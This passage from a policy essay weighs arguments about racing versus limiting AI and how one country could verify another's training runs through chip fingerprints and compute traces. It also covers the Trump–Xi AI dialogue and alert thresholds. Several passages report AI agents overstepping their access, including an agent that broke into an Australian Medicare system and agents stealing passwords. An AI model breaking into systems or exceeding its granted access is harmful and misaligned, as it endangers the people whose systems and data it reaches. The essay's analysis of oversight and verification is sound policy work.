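Representative Mike Lawler argued that if the United States slows down while others speed up, the result is "someone else's AI", and that Americans should not "regulate ourselves into second place" (IANS). Trump was similarly reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also called fears about AI "a hoax", though he has said that "we have to be careful".

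The objection is a strong one against halting development. A country that stopped training new models would lose some commercial and military advantage and would still be exposed to accidents involving foreign models. The agent in the Medicare case belonged to an American company and broke into an Australian system, so even a careful government can't protect itself by restraining only its own developers.

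The argument that limits help foreign rivals is weaker against a ban on conduct than against a halt. An agent that stays out of other people's computers can process invoices or write software as well as one that breaks in, so a foreign rival gains little by allowing break-ins. Monitoring compliance takes computing power and staff, but this costs much less than a halt would, and customers may prefer agents they can trust.

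Even if enforcing the limit means a halt, the benefit of winning the race is limited. Suppose that racing ahead would bring a country a benefit *b* but add a probability *p* of a disaster that does it harm *C*. Racing is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *p* × *C*. If the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, racing is worthwhile only if the added risk is below 1%. Lawler could accept this arithmetic and reply that the disaster may come anyway if China continues. That reply would be much weaker if each country could check that the other had stopped.

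A short American delay may also be less risky than Lawler suggests. Bessent claims that China is "probably many years behind" in making advanced chips, and on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to American ones, including through rented data centres abroad (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). However, Bessent has an interest in making the policy look successful. The restrictions also make China less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together.

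### What one country could check in another

Large training runs leave physical traces. The California and New York laws begin to apply to models trained with 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might run at 40% of that speed in practice, so 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to train such a model. They would draw around 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images can show a building large enough to hold that many chips, along with its cooling equipment, and inspectors can compare the images with records of electricity and chip sales.

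These traces reveal that a data centre exists, but not what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then sample some of the chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the record.

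Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. Neither is true today, and a country could keep a secret stock or smuggle chips in. Better methods may also let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

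Agents' behaviour is much harder to verify. A few chips can run many agents, and an attack may be over in an afternoon. The hardware looks the same whether the agents are reconciling invoices or stealing passwords. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the logs and know what access each agent had. Those logs contain customers' private information and companies' secrets, which neither government would willingly show the other.

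Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, Russia and the United States could each inspect the other's declared missiles and warheads up to 18 times a year. A limit on training AI models could use a similar system. For a limit on AI agents' conduct, each country would have to rely on victims' reports and on the other government's willingness to investigate its own companies.

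### The US–China dialogue so far

After meeting in Washington on 24 September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

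In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the United States expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had not announced who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

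The choice of threshold would greatly affect which incidents trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce frequent alerts, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. Chan's would probably have excluded every publicly known incident of 2026.

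Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement yet. If the June breach had hit a Chinese hospital instead of Medicare, Washington could not have warned Beijing before OpenAI discovered it in August. Even then, OpenAI would have had no federal duty to report it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

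The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These limits differ, because a drone that chooses a single target makes a military decision but may not carry out a major action. The Chinese state agency Xinhua gave a more general account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

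Xi and President Biden reached a narrower and clearer agreement earlier, in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement includes a penalty or a way to check compliance, and neither would apply to a civilian AI agent that hacked a hospital.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A realistic next step would be to agree on a threshold for alerts and a staffed contact point on each side, since neither requires inspectors or sharing trade secrets.
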